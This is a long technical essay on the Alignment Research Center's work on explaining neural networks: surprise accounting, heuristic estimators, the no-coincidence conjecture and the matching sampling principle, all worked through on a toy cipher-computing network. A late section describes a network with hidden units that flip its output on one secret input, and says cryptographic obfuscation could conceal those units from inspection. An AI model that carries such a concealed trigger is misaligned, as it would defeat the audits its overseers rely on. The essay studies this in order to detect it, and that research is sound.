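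The best argument for citing the function is that it may help someone find the mechanism, even though naming F_k takes 2,128 bits and saves none until the mechanism is added. In the Boolean circuit, the pattern of NOT gates likewise took about as many bits to describe as it saved, and became valuable only when the pattern of AND and OR gates completed it. *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* notes that a circuit can have a surprising property for a reason that nobody can check, or even guess, without a secret key. Knowing F_k lets someone search the weights for the rounds of AES, which they might otherwise never recognise.

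Surprise accounting doesn't count this help, because it scores only finished explanations, not the work of finding them. ARC hopes to find explanations automatically by adjusting their parameters with gradient descent to lower the total surprise. Naming F_k without the mechanism raises the total, so such a search would tend to move away from explanations that do this.

Naming F_k can also mislead a listener who takes it to mean that the network computes F_k. Suppose a network memorised 50,000 rows and gets exactly half of the other 15,536 right. A listener who gives the network a 50% chance of being right on each held-out row gets 15,536 bits of surprise from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A listener who gives it a 99% chance gets about 51,700 bits, because each wrong answer carries about 6.6.

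A network that outputs 50% on every row has the loss expected from coin flips, so naming the cipher removes no surprise. Similarly, ARC says that for a circuit that computes a cryptographic hash function, one would not expect to do better than treating the output as random.

### Lookup tables as explanations

When a network has memorised the cipher's table, the obvious explanation of its success is a lookup table, a row-by-row check that the weights produce the right label. Each successful check is a one-bit coincidence, so the explanation takes 65,536 bits and leaves no surprise, which gives the same total as no explanation.

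ARC says that when a network memorises facts, an explanation that uses how the network generalises may have a lower total than a lookup table. If none does, the lookup table is good enough.

When the labels are coin flips, a counting argument shows that no explanation does much better. Under any distribution over random networks, each network outputs exactly one of the 2^65,536 possible tables, so the tables' probabilities add up to one and average 2^−65,536. At most one table in 2^100 can be more than 2^100 times as likely as the average. The total surprise is at least −log₂ of the table's probability, so for all the other tables, no explanation can save more than 100 bits.

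The cipher's table was not drawn at random from all tables, so this argument does not cover it directly. But if an efficient procedure could train a network on this table and find a much shorter explanation without the key, it would amount to an attack on the cipher. The same procedure would almost always fail on a table of coin flips, so it could be used to distinguish the two. Having the key does not obviously help either, because the training procedure never used it.

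The lookup table needs 65,536 bits to account for the agreement between the weights and each label. Replacing its list of labels with F_k shortens the description of the labels from 65,536 bits to 2,128, but the question already supplies the labels, and their agreement with the weights still takes 65,536 bits to account for. A perfect fit to coin-flip labels, which have no short description, would need the same number. The fit would be less surprising to someone who had a reason to expect the weights to agree with whatever labels the experimenter supplied. The training procedure could provide such a reason, but the name of the cipher could not.

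The test for a complete explanation has a problem with memorising networks when the function also has a compact circuit. For example, a network could memorise the whole table for 32-bit inputs. On the figures above, a large enough random network would run AES with a probability of about 2^−75,000, and any network that did so would also match the table. Training would therefore have applied at most about 75,000 bits of optimisation, measured by the rarity of the outcome. The lookup table takes more than four billion bits to specify, so it fails the test badly, even though the memorising network contains no copy of AES that a shorter explanation could describe.

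This difficulty goes away if the bits of optimisation measure how strongly training selected this particular network, including how it works, instead of how rare its success is. ARC's definition refers to the bits "used to select the model", which fits either reading.

### Comparison with minimum description length

Surprise accounting closely resembles the minimum description length principle, which favours the model of a dataset that minimises the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe the data given the model. ARC notes that total surprise is very similar to the Bayesian information criterion, a related score that penalises a statistical model for each free parameter and for fitting the data poorly.

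*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) applies description length to a neural network. (ARC-AGI is a set of reasoning puzzles, unrelated to the Alignment Research Center.) The method, CompressARC, overfits a network to the puzzles. A program can then contain the network's weights instead of the puzzles and use the weights to recover the puzzles, along with solutions. The bits in the weights count toward the program's length, which turns the search for the shortest program into a problem that gradient descent can work on.

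CompressARC uses a network to describe data, so any other network that gives a shorter description is an improvement, whereas surprise accounting is for explaining a particular network that the investigator cannot replace. For example, the shortest description of the Boolean circuit's 256 outputs is "always TRUE", so minimum description length would favour a much simpler circuit that ignores its inputs. That doesn't explain why the original circuit never outputs FALSE.

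The two methods therefore give very different results for the experimenter's answer. F_k saves 63,408 of 65,536 bits, or nearly 97%, as a description of the table, but it saves nothing and adds 2,128 bits as an explanation of the network's success. People who find the answer satisfying are probably judging it as a description of the data.

### The choice of reference class

All these bit counts depend on the definition of a random circuit or network. In the Boolean example, noticing the final OR gate took one bit because ARC assumed that every gate was equally likely to be an AND or an OR. If the gate could have been any of the 16 possible functions of two bits, noticing the OR would have taken four bits. If circuit builders always made the bottom half the negation of the top, only the final gate would need checking, and the total would be one bit instead of 23. The distribution an explanation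 uses for comparison is its reference class, and ARC has published no general rule for choosing one.

For the cipher network, the choice of reference class can change whether citing the function counts as a good explanation. Among networks with random weights, one that matches F_k is an enormous coincidence, and naming F_k does nothing to reduce it. But suppose the reference class consists of networks that training has fitted perfectly to some unspecified table. At first, a listener can't predict the outputs of a network from this class, and they carry 65,536 bits of surprise. Once the experimenter says that the table came from F_k, the listener can predict every output. The total surprise falls to 2,128 bits, and the experimenter's answer looks like an excellent explanation.

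A defender of the answer can say that networks are well known to fit their training data, so the natural comparison is with other networks that fit theirs. A critic can reply that the questioner wanted to understand the fit itself, which this comparison takes for granted. Surprise accounting cannot settle the disagreement, because both sides can count their bits correctly. But if the question is why the network succeeds, the critic is right, since comparing it only with other successful networks cannot explain its success.

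Philosophers have a similar debate about which facts call for explanation. *Extraordinary Types* (2020) explores the view, inspired by George Schlesinger, that a fact calls for explanation when it belongs to an extraordinary type. This view fits the cipher network quite well. An untrained network also outputs some table, and if its outputs behave like coin flips, that exact table is just as improbable as the cipher's, yet nobody asks why it came up. The trained network's table calls for explanation because it belongs to an extraordinary type, the tables that match labels fixed in advance. But someone still has to decide which types are extraordinary, much as ARC has to choose a reference class.

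One response is to define surprise relative to what a person knows. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) treats an estimate as a best guess based on stated facts. Before any calculation, a reasonable guess for the sixth decimal digit of √101 is 4.5, the average of the digits 0 to 9. After seeing a proof that the digit is 5, a person should guess 5. Neither guess requires assuming that √101 was drawn at random. On this view, the cipher network's success is surprising to someone who knows only the labels, and less surprising to someone who also knows how training works.

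The same paper tries a more objective requirement, that the estimator's errors average out to zero over a chosen distribution of mathematical expressions. This is precise, but someone has to choose the distribution, and even then the requirement can be very hard to meet. For the expected product of correlated normal variables, Christiano and colleagues show that computing one kind of accurate estimator is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

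Another possibility is to include the reference class in the explanation. A researcher at ARC suggested in 2026 that a very unusual set of weights can be thought of as typical of some other distribution. An explanation would then describe that distribution, and the length of the description would count against the explanation. For a network that has memorised the cipher's table, a natural candidate is the distribution of weights that training on this table produces. Describing it requires specifying the architecture and the training procedure as well as F_k.

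## The cited function as advice to a heuristic estimator

Surprise accounting scores an explanation by its length and by how much it leaves unexplained. In more recent work, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) instead judges an explanation by whether it helps an algorithm, called a heuristic estimator, estimate what a network does. The estimator takes a precisely defined quantity, such as the share of inputs on which a network outputs 1, along with arguments about it, and returns a best guess. ARC's *Research update* on the subject compares the estimator to a proof checker, which checks the proofs it receives but doesn't look for them. If an argument proves that a quantity lies between two limits, the estimate must lie between them too. But a heuristic estimator also accepts arguments that fall short of proof, and later arguments can overturn earlier ones.

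The experimenter's answer can serve as an argument of this kind. The test is then whether an estimator does better with the name of F_k than without it.

### The presumption of independence

An estimator starts from a guess based on ARC's presumption of independence, the rule that it should treat quantities as unrelated until given an argument that they are connected. For example, the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) outputs 1 only if all four of its inputs are 1. Treating the four as unrelated coin flips gives a probability of 1/16. The true probability is 1/8 because x₂ appears twice, and the estimator can correct its guess when given an argument that includes this fact.

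For cryptographic functions, the same presumption gives estimates that nobody can check by brute force. One example from the Alignment Research Center is whether SHA-256 turns any 256-bit input into all zeros. There are 2^256 inputs, and each has a 2^−256 chance of producing all zeros if the outputs behave like independent random strings. The expected number of such inputs is therefore one, and the probability that at least one exists is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

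The presumption also determines what an estimator may conclude from testing some of the inputs. In ARC's example, each number up to 2^30 scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. The default guess is zero. Given the scores of m numbers, ordinary sampling divides the sum of those scores by m, which assumes that the untested numbers have a similar average. A mechanistic estimator divides the sum by 2^30, because each score replaces the default guess for one number and leaves the rest at zero. The estimator may pick the numbers at random, as long as it doesn't generalise from them to the untested ones.

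This rule can produce strange results. ARC considers a network with n-bit inputs whose average output should be 0 according to a simple argument, but which outputs 1 on all hundred inputs the estimator tries. The estimator should return 100/2^n, whereas sampling would return 1. If the network outputs 1 on every input, ARC believes a short explanation for this exists, but the estimator can't return 1 until it receives that explanation.

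### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The belief that such explanations exist is Gowers's principle, which ARC turned into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. The gates of a reversible circuit lose no information, so different inputs always give different outputs. A reversible circuit C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits therefore permutes the set of all 3n-bit strings. The surprising property, P(C), is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

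There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and a random shuffle would send each of them to an output ending in n zeros with probability 2^−n. The chance that this never happens is about

(1 − 2^−n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n)

For n = 10, a random shuffle should do it about 1,024 times, and the chance that it never does is about e^−1,024. Some circuits have the property anyway, such as one that negates every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones.

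The conjecture is that some structure in the circuit always accounts for the property, and that a short string can point it out. More exactly, there is a verifier V, an algorithm that takes a circuit C and an advice string π and runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size. V meets two conditions:

- For every circuit C with the property P, there is advice π, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
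- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

With 100% instead of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which means that for every problem where a short certificate can confirm that a solution exists, a short certificate can also confirm that none exists. ARC doesn't believe that, and the 99% condition is much weaker. It lets V accept some circuits that lack the property if their structure might have produced it. For example, a circuit might leave its first n bits alone and scramble the rest. The calculation above gives such a circuit about a 1/e chance of having P, so V may have to accept it on that evidence.

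We can apply the conjecture's two conditions to the cipher network, though ARC does not. Here the surprising property is that a network agrees with F_k on every input, and the advice is the statement that it does. A verifier that accepted this statement without checking would also accept it for random networks, and so fail the 99% condition. A verifier that compared the network with the cipher on a few hundred inputs would meet both conditions, because almost every random network would fail the comparison, but the comparison would not explain how the weights work.

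ARC had the same problem with an earlier version of the conjecture, in which the surprising property was that a circuit always outputs 1. A verifier could test this without advice by trying some inputs, so ARC chose a property that is hard to test by sampling. In a random reversible circuit, only about one in 2^n of the relevant inputs violates P, so finding a violation by trial takes about 2^n attempts. The conjecture isn't a useful test of the experimenter's answer because agreement with a cipher is easy to check by sampling.

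### The matching sampling principle

In 2025, ARC adopted a standard that compares explanations with sampling directly. Let M_θ be a network with weights θ that takes a context c and an input x. The context selects a question, and the task is to estimate the average of M_θ(c, x) over random inputs x. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every architecture has an estimator G for this task. G receives the weights, the context, a tolerance ε and some advice π. For any weights θ, there is advice no longer than a constant times the size of θ with which G meets three requirements for every ε:

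- It takes no longer than order 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, satisfies E_c[(G − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].
- It is mechanistic.

The right-hand side is the expected squared error of ordinary sampling. Averaging N random runs gives an error of the variance divided by N, and here N is 1/ε². If the principle holds, deduction from a network's structure, with suitable advice, is never worse than sampling for the same computing time. ARC hopes that an estimator this good in the worst case would do far better than sampling on trained networks, because they have so much structure to exploit.

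The advice is supposed to describe structure, leaving the estimator to work out the effects of chance. ARC gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 about 49% of the time, although a simple argument predicts 50%. Perhaps only ten of the bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Good advice would identify those ten bits, and the estimator would then use its time to run through the combinations and compute the 49%.

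ARC has an estimator that beats sampling for random networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study networks in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. Their algorithm starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates means, covariances and higher-order statistics layer by layer until it reaches the output, without running any input through the network. For a fixed depth, polynomial activation functions and a small error tolerance ε, they prove that it needs time proportional to n/ε², where n is the width, while sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε². In experiments at width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they fell behind sampling at the most detailed setting.

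Random weights have no special structure, so this estimator needs no advice. Trained networks remain an open problem. Wu and colleagues expect that an estimator for them will need to know how training selected the weights. Their statement of the principle assumes access to the training trajectory or selection process.

### Estimating the average output

The cipher network shows when an estimator needs advice and whether the function's name can serve as that advice. The calculations in this part and the next apply ARC's principle to the running example, but ARC has not published them.

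Suppose that a network matches F_k on all n-bit inputs, and the estimator must estimate how often it outputs 1. Without advice, the estimator guesses 1/2. If F_k is pseudorandom, its 2^n outputs should behave like coin flips, so the expected squared error of the guess is the variance of their average, 1/(4·2^n). A single output has variance of about 1/4, so the principle allows an error of about ε²/4. The guess is therefore accurate enough as long as 1/ε², the number of runs available for sampling, is less than 2^n. When 1/ε² reaches 2^n, the estimator can run the network on every input and calculate the average exactly.

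The estimator never needs advice for this question. With 16-bit inputs, the guess of 1/2 is typically off by about 0.002, compared with about 0.016 for an estimate from 1,000 samples. If the estimator has spare time, it can run half of the 65,536 rows and assume an average of 1/2 for the rest, which halves the expected squared error of the original guess.

Naming F_k doesn't improve the guess, because the guess relies only on the outputs looking like coin flips. Someone who knows that the network computes F_k could average the cipher's outputs instead of the network's, but that still takes 2^n evaluations, so it saves time only if the cipher is faster to run.

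For a different function, the estimator might need advice but not the key. Suppose the experimenter used a function that returns 1 only when the first two bits of the ciphertext are both 1. The average would be about 1/4, and a guess of 1/2 would be worse than sampling with just four runs. Advice that the network's output is the AND of two apparently unrelated bits would correct the guess to 1/4 without including the key or the name of the cipher.

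### Estimating the agreement with F_k

The other question is how often the network's output matches F_k. If an estimator treats the outputs and the labels as unrelated, its estimate is 1/2. The true rate is 1, so the squared error is 1/4.

The network matches on every input, so the comparison has no variance and the principle allows no error. Sampling achieves this with a single run, because any input gives a match. After 1,000 matches out of 1,000 in the running example, a mechanistic estimator without advice must still count the other 64,536 rows at 1/2 each, so its estimate is only 0.508, when the true value is 1.

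The estimator therefore needs advice, but the statement that the training labels came from F_k is not enough. As under surprise accounting, the question already contains F_k, and the estimator lacks a link between F_k and the weights. The advice could state that these weights compute F_k, and an estimator that takes this statement as given returns 1. If the network works by carrying out the steps of AES, the advice could also map its units onto those steps, so that the estimator could deduce from the weights that the network matches F_k. If the network has memorised the table, a deduction would have to go through the stored rows.

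The advice "These weights compute F_k" is well within the length limit. By the earlier figures, it takes about 2,128 bits, while the network could have 131,088 weights.

It is less clear whether an estimator that relies on this statement is mechanistic, a term that ARC has not formally defined. According to ARC, the usual definition is that a mechanistic estimator never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour it has seen. Relying on the statement does not break this rule. But ARC also describes mechanistic estimation as finding the reason why the expected output is what it is. An estimator that replaces the network with F_k doesn't use the weights, so it finds no reason in them.

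The source of the statement also matters. If the experimenter tested a few thousand inputs and concluded that the network computes F_k everywhere, the advice would rest on the kind of generalisation that the estimator has to avoid. In the basic version of the running example, the experimenter can avoid this by checking every row of the table.

### Advice that contains the answer

ARC noticed that the principle would be trivial without contexts, because the advice could contain the average output and the estimator could copy it. ARC therefore requires good estimates for random contexts. A 64-bit context c has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible values, and advice limited to the size of the weights can't list an answer for each one. The estimator only has to be accurate on average over the contexts, because a specially chosen context could contain a program too complicated for any fixed advice to explain.

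For the cipher network, this solution depends on the choice of contexts. Suppose c is the first half of the input and x is the second half. The network matches F_k in every context, so the single number 1 is still enough advice to answer every question about agreement.

Other contexts rule out this advice. For example, let c be a whole number from 0 to 255, and compare the network with an altered cipher that flips the label whenever the last eight bits of the input, read as a number, are less than c. A network that computes F_k matches the altered labels on a fraction 1 − c/256 of the inputs, so the number 1 is the right answer only when c = 0. If the estimator is told instead that the weights compute F_k, it can get the right answer for every c by working out how often the altered labels differ from the originals.

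Random contexts thus distinguish advice that states one result from advice that states which function the network computes. Someone who knows that the network computes F_k can, with enough time, answer any question about its outputs. But random contexts only rule out advice that lists answers, and a short rule for producing them can still pass. "These weights compute F_k" is such a rule, even though it describes none of the steps by which the weights produce the outputs.

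### Advice that the estimator cannot verify

An estimator that uses the advice "these weights compute F_k" has to accept it without checking it. ARC gives two reasons for not requiring advice that the estimator can verify. The first concerns "train and explain", a version of the principle in which a second procedure writes the advice while training runs. This version already guarantees accurate estimates on average over training runs, so the estimator doesn't need to check the advice separately.

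ARC's other reason is that some true advice has no short verification. Suppose training tries many random sets of weights and keeps one whose average output happens to be unusually high. No structure in the weights explains the high average. A procedure with access to the search can report the high average but can't demonstrate it briefly, so the estimator has to accept the report without verifying it. ARC thinks advice should leave out accidents, except when they result from how training selected the weights.

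This argument helps the experimenter. Someone who watched a network memorise the table can truthfully report that it reproduces the table's labels, even if nobody can quickly confirm this from the weights. But the estimator benefits from learning that training succeeded, not from learning the name of the cipher.

ARC also describes a version in which the estimator must be able to verify the advice. This version gives the estimator more time, about |θ|/ε² runs of the network instead of 1/ε², to compensate for how strongly training may have selected the weights. ARC prefers the other version, partly because it doesn't expect the extra time to be practical.

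In the running example, the extra time would make advice unnecessary. Even at ε = 1, a network with 131,088 weights would give the estimator time for about 131,000 runs, twice the size of the table. With 64-bit inputs and the same number of weights, however, the estimator could check only about one input in 140 trillion, so it would have to use the structure of the weights to verify the advice.

### A network with one exceptional input

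Suppose a network matches F_k on every n-bit input except x*, where it gives the opposite answer. The statement "These weights compute F_k" is then false, and we can calculate whether the matching sampling principle would penalise an estimator for treating it as true.

The estimator returns an agreement of 1, and the truth is 1 − 2^−n, so the squared error is 2^−2n. The result of the comparison now has a small variance, 2^−n(1 − 2^−n), and the principle allows an error of ε² times this. The false advice therefore meets the standard whenever

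1/ε² ≤ 2^n − 1

This covers every case except those in which the estimator has time to run all 2^n inputs, in which case it would find x* without advice. Until it can check every input, an estimator that believes the false statement is never worse than sampling, because sampling would probably miss the exception too. With 16-bit inputs, 1,000 random runs miss x* about 98.5% of the time.

Random contexts don't solve the problem. If c is one part of the input and x is the rest, the exception lies in only one context, and averaging over contexts gives the same inequality, with the length of x in place of n.

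The exception may still matter a great deal, because ARC's main purpose is to estimate the probability of rare and catastrophic failures. An estimator that follows the advice guesses zero for how often the network departs from F_k, when the true rate is 2^−n. The absolute error is tiny, but the estimate misses the failure completely. In their experiments on rare events in random networks, Wu and colleagues used a stricter measure, the size of the error relative to the probability. By this measure, sampling with N runs does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1/N. With about as much computation as N = 5,695 runs, their algorithm kept the relative error below 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N.

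An account of the mechanism could reveal the exception. If an engineer built the network to run AES and then added a few units that recognise x* and flip the output, a map from the units to the steps of AES would not account for those units. However, the engineer might be able to hide them. As ARC notes, most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, which means rewriting a program so that an efficient observer can learn nothing from its code except how it behaves. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record structure as it forms, since analysing the finished weights might be hopeless.

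A more careful experimenter might also catch the exception, depending on where it came from. If someone flipped the label of x* in the dataset, then F_k is not quite the data-generating function, and an accurate answer would mention the change. But if training failed to fit that row, the labels did all come from F_k, so the experimenter's answer would be true even though the network does not compute F_k.

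### Doubts about the conjecture and later work

Nobody has proved or disproved the no-coincidence conjecture. ARC thinks that if it is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out circuits that have the property by chance. If the conjecture is false, ARC says it might lose faith that neural networks can be explained in the sense ARC intends, and might change its research direction.

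*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a post written in response, shows that under an extra assumption the conjecture implies a stronger version of itself. Suppose V wrongly accepts up to 1% of the circuits that lack the property P. A fast procedure f can turn each circuit C into another circuit f(C) that lacks P exactly when C is one of these mistakes. A new verifier accepts C only if V accepts both C and f(C). If C has P, so does f(C), and suitable advice makes V accept both. If C is a mistake, f(C) lacks P, so V may reject f(C), and the new verifier would then reject C.

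The extra assumption is that each round removes at least a fixed share of the remaining mistakes. Repeating the step can then make the share of mistakes as small as one likes, though the verifier may need much more time and longer advice. The post's author leans towards thinking the conjecture is false, but points out that a disproof would be hard to find, since it would also prove P ≠ NP. One of ARC's researchers replied that the stronger version, with its longer running time and advice, seemed plausible and would not greatly reduce their confidence in the principle.

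Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, adapt the conjecture from circuits to neural networks. They first ask when a wide network with random weights behaves like a random function. Using an approximation for wide networks, they find that its outputs on different inputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function, which is applied at each unit, is non-linear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The function tanh meets this condition. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, meets it only if one subtracts a constant. In deep random ReLU networks, the outputs on different inputs become more alike with each layer.

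This result supports part of the reasoning about the cipher network. The outputs of a wide random tanh network should match the cipher's labels about half the time, as coin flips would, so 1/2 is a sensible default for the agreement. A random ReLU network that gave nearly the same answer everywhere would also match about half the labels, since about half are ones.

Dunbar and Aaronson then propose a conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. A network has the surprising property if none of the 2^n inputs made of 1s and −1s gives an output whose n numbers are all negative. As in ARC's version, a verifier must accept every network with the property, given suitable advice, and must reject 99% of random networks whatever the advice. Dunbar and Aaronson are agnostic about whether their conjecture is true. They add that if ARC's original conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits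 may be common and should be expected inside AI models.

The property in their conjecture seems to need adjusting, although they do not mention this. If the outputs behave like independent random ones, each input has a 2^−n chance of giving an all-negative output. With 2^n inputs, the expected number of such inputs is one, and by the same calculation as for SHA-256, about 37% (1/e) of random networks have none and so satisfy the property. A verifier that accepted all of these could not reject 99% of random networks. Requiring only half of the output numbers to be negative would make the property extremely rare, since about 2^(n/2) inputs to a random network should then violate it.

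After about three months at ARC, Dmitry Vaintrob thought that its work on heuristic arguments was misguided in trying to combine logic and statistics in one formal language. He changed his mind after connecting this work with the no-coincidence principle. If surprising behaviour in a circuit always has a reason, some reasons will be statistical, such as a surplus of OR gates near the output, and others will be mathematical facts, as when a circuit always outputs 0 because it searches for counterexamples to a true theorem. A theory of such reasons would therefore have to include both logic and statistics.

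Vaintrob still expects any sufficiently general version of the principle to fail or be unprovable, because of the limits Gödel found in logic and because cryptography can hide the reason for a circuit's behaviour. He also sees no single preferred presumption of independence, since different circuits have different parts that can be treated as unrelated. He would like ARC to spend less effort on universal questions and more on particular systems.

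The cipher network is one of the cryptographic cases that worry him. The experimenter can supply the hidden key, but the estimator would still need the rest of the explanation, and ARC doesn't yet know how to write it. In a 2026 account of its research, ARC says that compression is its best current guess for how to communicate structure to an estimator, and admits that its researchers don't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

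## The full training recipe as a short description of the weights

The experimenter can give a fuller answer by naming F_k and everything else that went into training: the architecture, the optimiser settings, the number of steps and the seed. This training recipe is a program that produces the exact weights, provided it also fixes the order of the arithmetic, because computers round as they add and a different order gives slightly different sums. The recipe accounts for details that the name of F_k leaves open, such as why one weight is 0.0371 rather than 0.0402.

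The recipe is also short. If each weight in the network with 131,088 weights is a 32-bit number, the weights take up 4,194,816 bits. A training program might need 20,000 bits, including the 2,128 for F_k, so it would be about 210 times shorter than the weights it produces. These figures and the other calculations for the cipher network below are illustrations, not published results.

A program that regenerates an object may do little to explain it. Someone who wants a network's weights explained already has the weights, and running the training recipe only produces a second copy.

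### Kolmogorov complexity and sophistication

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and halts. The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant. A string of a million zeros has a very low complexity, while a ​string of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity close to a million. Finzi and colleagues give the general rule that fewer than one n-bit string in 2^c has a complexity of n − c or less.

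By this measure the cipher network's weights are extremely unusual, since K is at most 20,000 for a string of over four million bits. ARC says it is easy to show that any strange property of a model lowers its Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose a fraction 1/2^b of all weight settings have the property, and a short program can test for it. Another program can then go through all settings in order, count the ones that pass, and stop when the count reaches a given number. Specifying that number takes b fewer bits than specifying the weights themselves.

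A short description of a network's weights does not show that there is anything in its behaviour to explain. An untrained network's starting weights come from a random-number generator and a seed, so a program even shorter than the full training recipe can produce them, yet the network gets only half the table right.

Sophistication is an attempt to measure only the structure in a string. A string of coin flips has high complexity, but "it's random" covers everything important about it. The idea is to find a simple set S in which x is a typical member, and to count only the bits needed to describe S:

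soph_c(x) = min over sets S of { K(S) : K(x | S) > log₂|S| − c }

Here K(x | S) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given S. The condition requires that this program be no more than c bits shorter than the number of bits needed to give x's position in a list of S's elements.

For the cipher network, let S be the set of weights that the recipe produces across all 128-bit keys and 64-bit seeds. The experimenter drew the key and seed at random, so the actual weights should be a typical member of S, and the sophistication is at most about 20,000 − 192 = 19,808 bits. On this measure, the definition of AES is part of the structure, while the value of k is noise, like the seed. The upper bound would be much the same for a network that had memorised the table, learned nothing or learned a weak function, because the recipes are about equally long, so sophistication doesn't reveal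 the mechanism either.

Neither measure is computable, because both allow programs that run for any length of time. Finzi and colleagues explain that high-sophistication strings exist, but that nobody can prove a particular string's sophistication exceeds a certain constant, usually a few thousand bits at most.

Time-bounded versions avoid some of these difficulties. K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps, and time-bounded sophistication adds a similar limit. The recipe qualifies as a description under K^t only if t is long enough to run the training. Training a network with N weights on D examples, counting repeats, takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. A thousand passes over the 65,536 rows would take about 5 × 10^13 operations, or roughly 390 million per weight. If t is much smaller, the weights may have no description shorter than a plain list of them.

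### Longer and faster programs

The program AlphaZero shows why the time limit matters. It learned chess and other board games by playing against itself, without any human games, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a seed completely determine its weights. According to Finzi and colleagues, theories that ignore computing time imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, although its weights hold megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the values of pieces.

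ARC uses the same example in its 2026 account to suggest what advice to an estimator might look like. The advice would begin with the training recipe, a short program that trains AlphaZero, and then add a series of longer and longer programs, each faster to run than the one before. ARC describes its ideas in this area as half-baked.

In 2025, ARC proposed a stricter standard called efficient compression. A program is efficiently compressible if a significantly shorter program can construct it in time proportional to its length and then run it. ARC hopes that any structure that would mislead an estimator also makes an efficient compression possible. If so, solving the estimation problem would take two steps. ARC would first find an estimator that needs no advice for programs with no efficient compression. For any other program, the advice would be an efficient compression, and the estimator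 would check that it rebuilds the program before working on the compression instead.

The training recipe falls far short of this standard, because hundreds of millions of operations per weight are not "proportional to its length" in any useful sense. It would also be poor advice in the running example. Running a network on one input takes about 2N operations, so repeating the training takes as much computation as 197 million runs. With that much computation, an estimator could test all 65,536 rows about 3,000 times.

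If an engineer builds a network to run AES, by contrast, a short program could write the cipher's gates and the key directly into the weights, with little computation per weight. That program would be an efficient compression of the weights, and it would also describe the mechanism.

Naming F_k might help shorten the description of the weights even for a network that has memorised the table. The weights must contain the 65,536 labels, and a program can recompute these from F_k fairly quickly. If someone found a fast way to rebuild the weights from the labels and some further data, F_k could replace the list of labels and save 63,408 bits, about 1.5% of the size of the weights. The other 98.5% would depend on how the network stores the labels and on details left over from the seed.

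### What selection explains

The recipe records how training selected the weights, as well as what they are. This can explain some of the network's success.

Suppose the experimenter trains on 32,768 rows, holds back the other 32,768, and finds that the network gets every training row right. We can explain this without naming the cipher. Training kept changing the weights in directions that lowered the loss on those rows, and a network of this size can fit any labels, so we would expect a perfect fit.

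Selecting a network because it fits the training rows doesn't explain right answers on the held-out rows. The simplest kind of selection draws random networks until one fits all 32,768 training rows. If a random network's answers behave like independent coin flips, this takes 32,768 bits of selection, none of which affects the held-out rows. The chosen network would still get only about 16,384 of the 32,768 held-out rows right, give or take 90, and its chance of getting them all right would be 2^−32,768.

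With AES, there is nothing more to explain, since no efficient training could be expected to do noticeably better than chance on the held-out rows. But suppose the label is the XOR of three of the 16 input bits. Gradient descent can learn this function, so a network might get all 65,536 rows right. To explain its success on the held-out half, we have to add that the weights compute the XOR of, say, bits 3, 7 and 12. There are only 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, so the training rows are easily enough to identify the right ones, and the same rule then gives the right answers on the held-out rows.

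The recipe also implies how well the network does on the held-out rows, because anyone can run it and test the result. But the AES and XOR recipes differ only in the function they name, and the AES recipe leads to chance performance while the XOR recipe leads to a perfect score. A reader can't tell which will succeed without running them or knowing something about ciphers, XOR and gradient descent that neither recipe contains.

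Wu and colleagues suggest that an estimator could use facts about selection by treating the weights as the sum of a structured part, which training selected for low loss, and a random part. They leave the details to future work. They conjecture that such an estimator, given the training history, could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having the two play, by reasoning about the rules and the strengths of the networks' strategies.

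### Regularities that need more than the rules

The rules of the Game of Life are even simpler than a training recipe. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are, and all other cells are off at the next step. Suppose two sensors on the grid, A and B, each fire on 0.1% of steps, and B fires a fixed time after A on 0.01% of steps. If the sensors were unrelated, this would happen on only about 0.0001% of steps, a hundredth as often.

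The correlation comes from gliders. A glider is a group of five live cells that regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. A glider that sets off A later reaches B. A program that applies the rules to the starting grid would reproduce this correlation without any reference to gliders, but the explanation has to include them. The explanation can also be longer than the rules, as in ARC's example of the 250-cell pattern.

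Finzi and colleagues found something similar when they trained transformers on rule 54, the cellular automaton that mixes order with disorder. The networks had to predict the row after many steps. Some had to give that row directly, while others could write out the rows in between. With little computing power, the direct networks did better, and they learned more structure as computing power increased, probably more of the moving patterns and how these collide. Past a certain amount of computing power, the networks that wrote out each row suddenly did better, and the shortest description of the data became much shorter. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had learned to apply the rule step by step. The best description is therefore short for an observer with enough time to apply the rule and longer for one with less time, much as in ARC's proposed series of programs.

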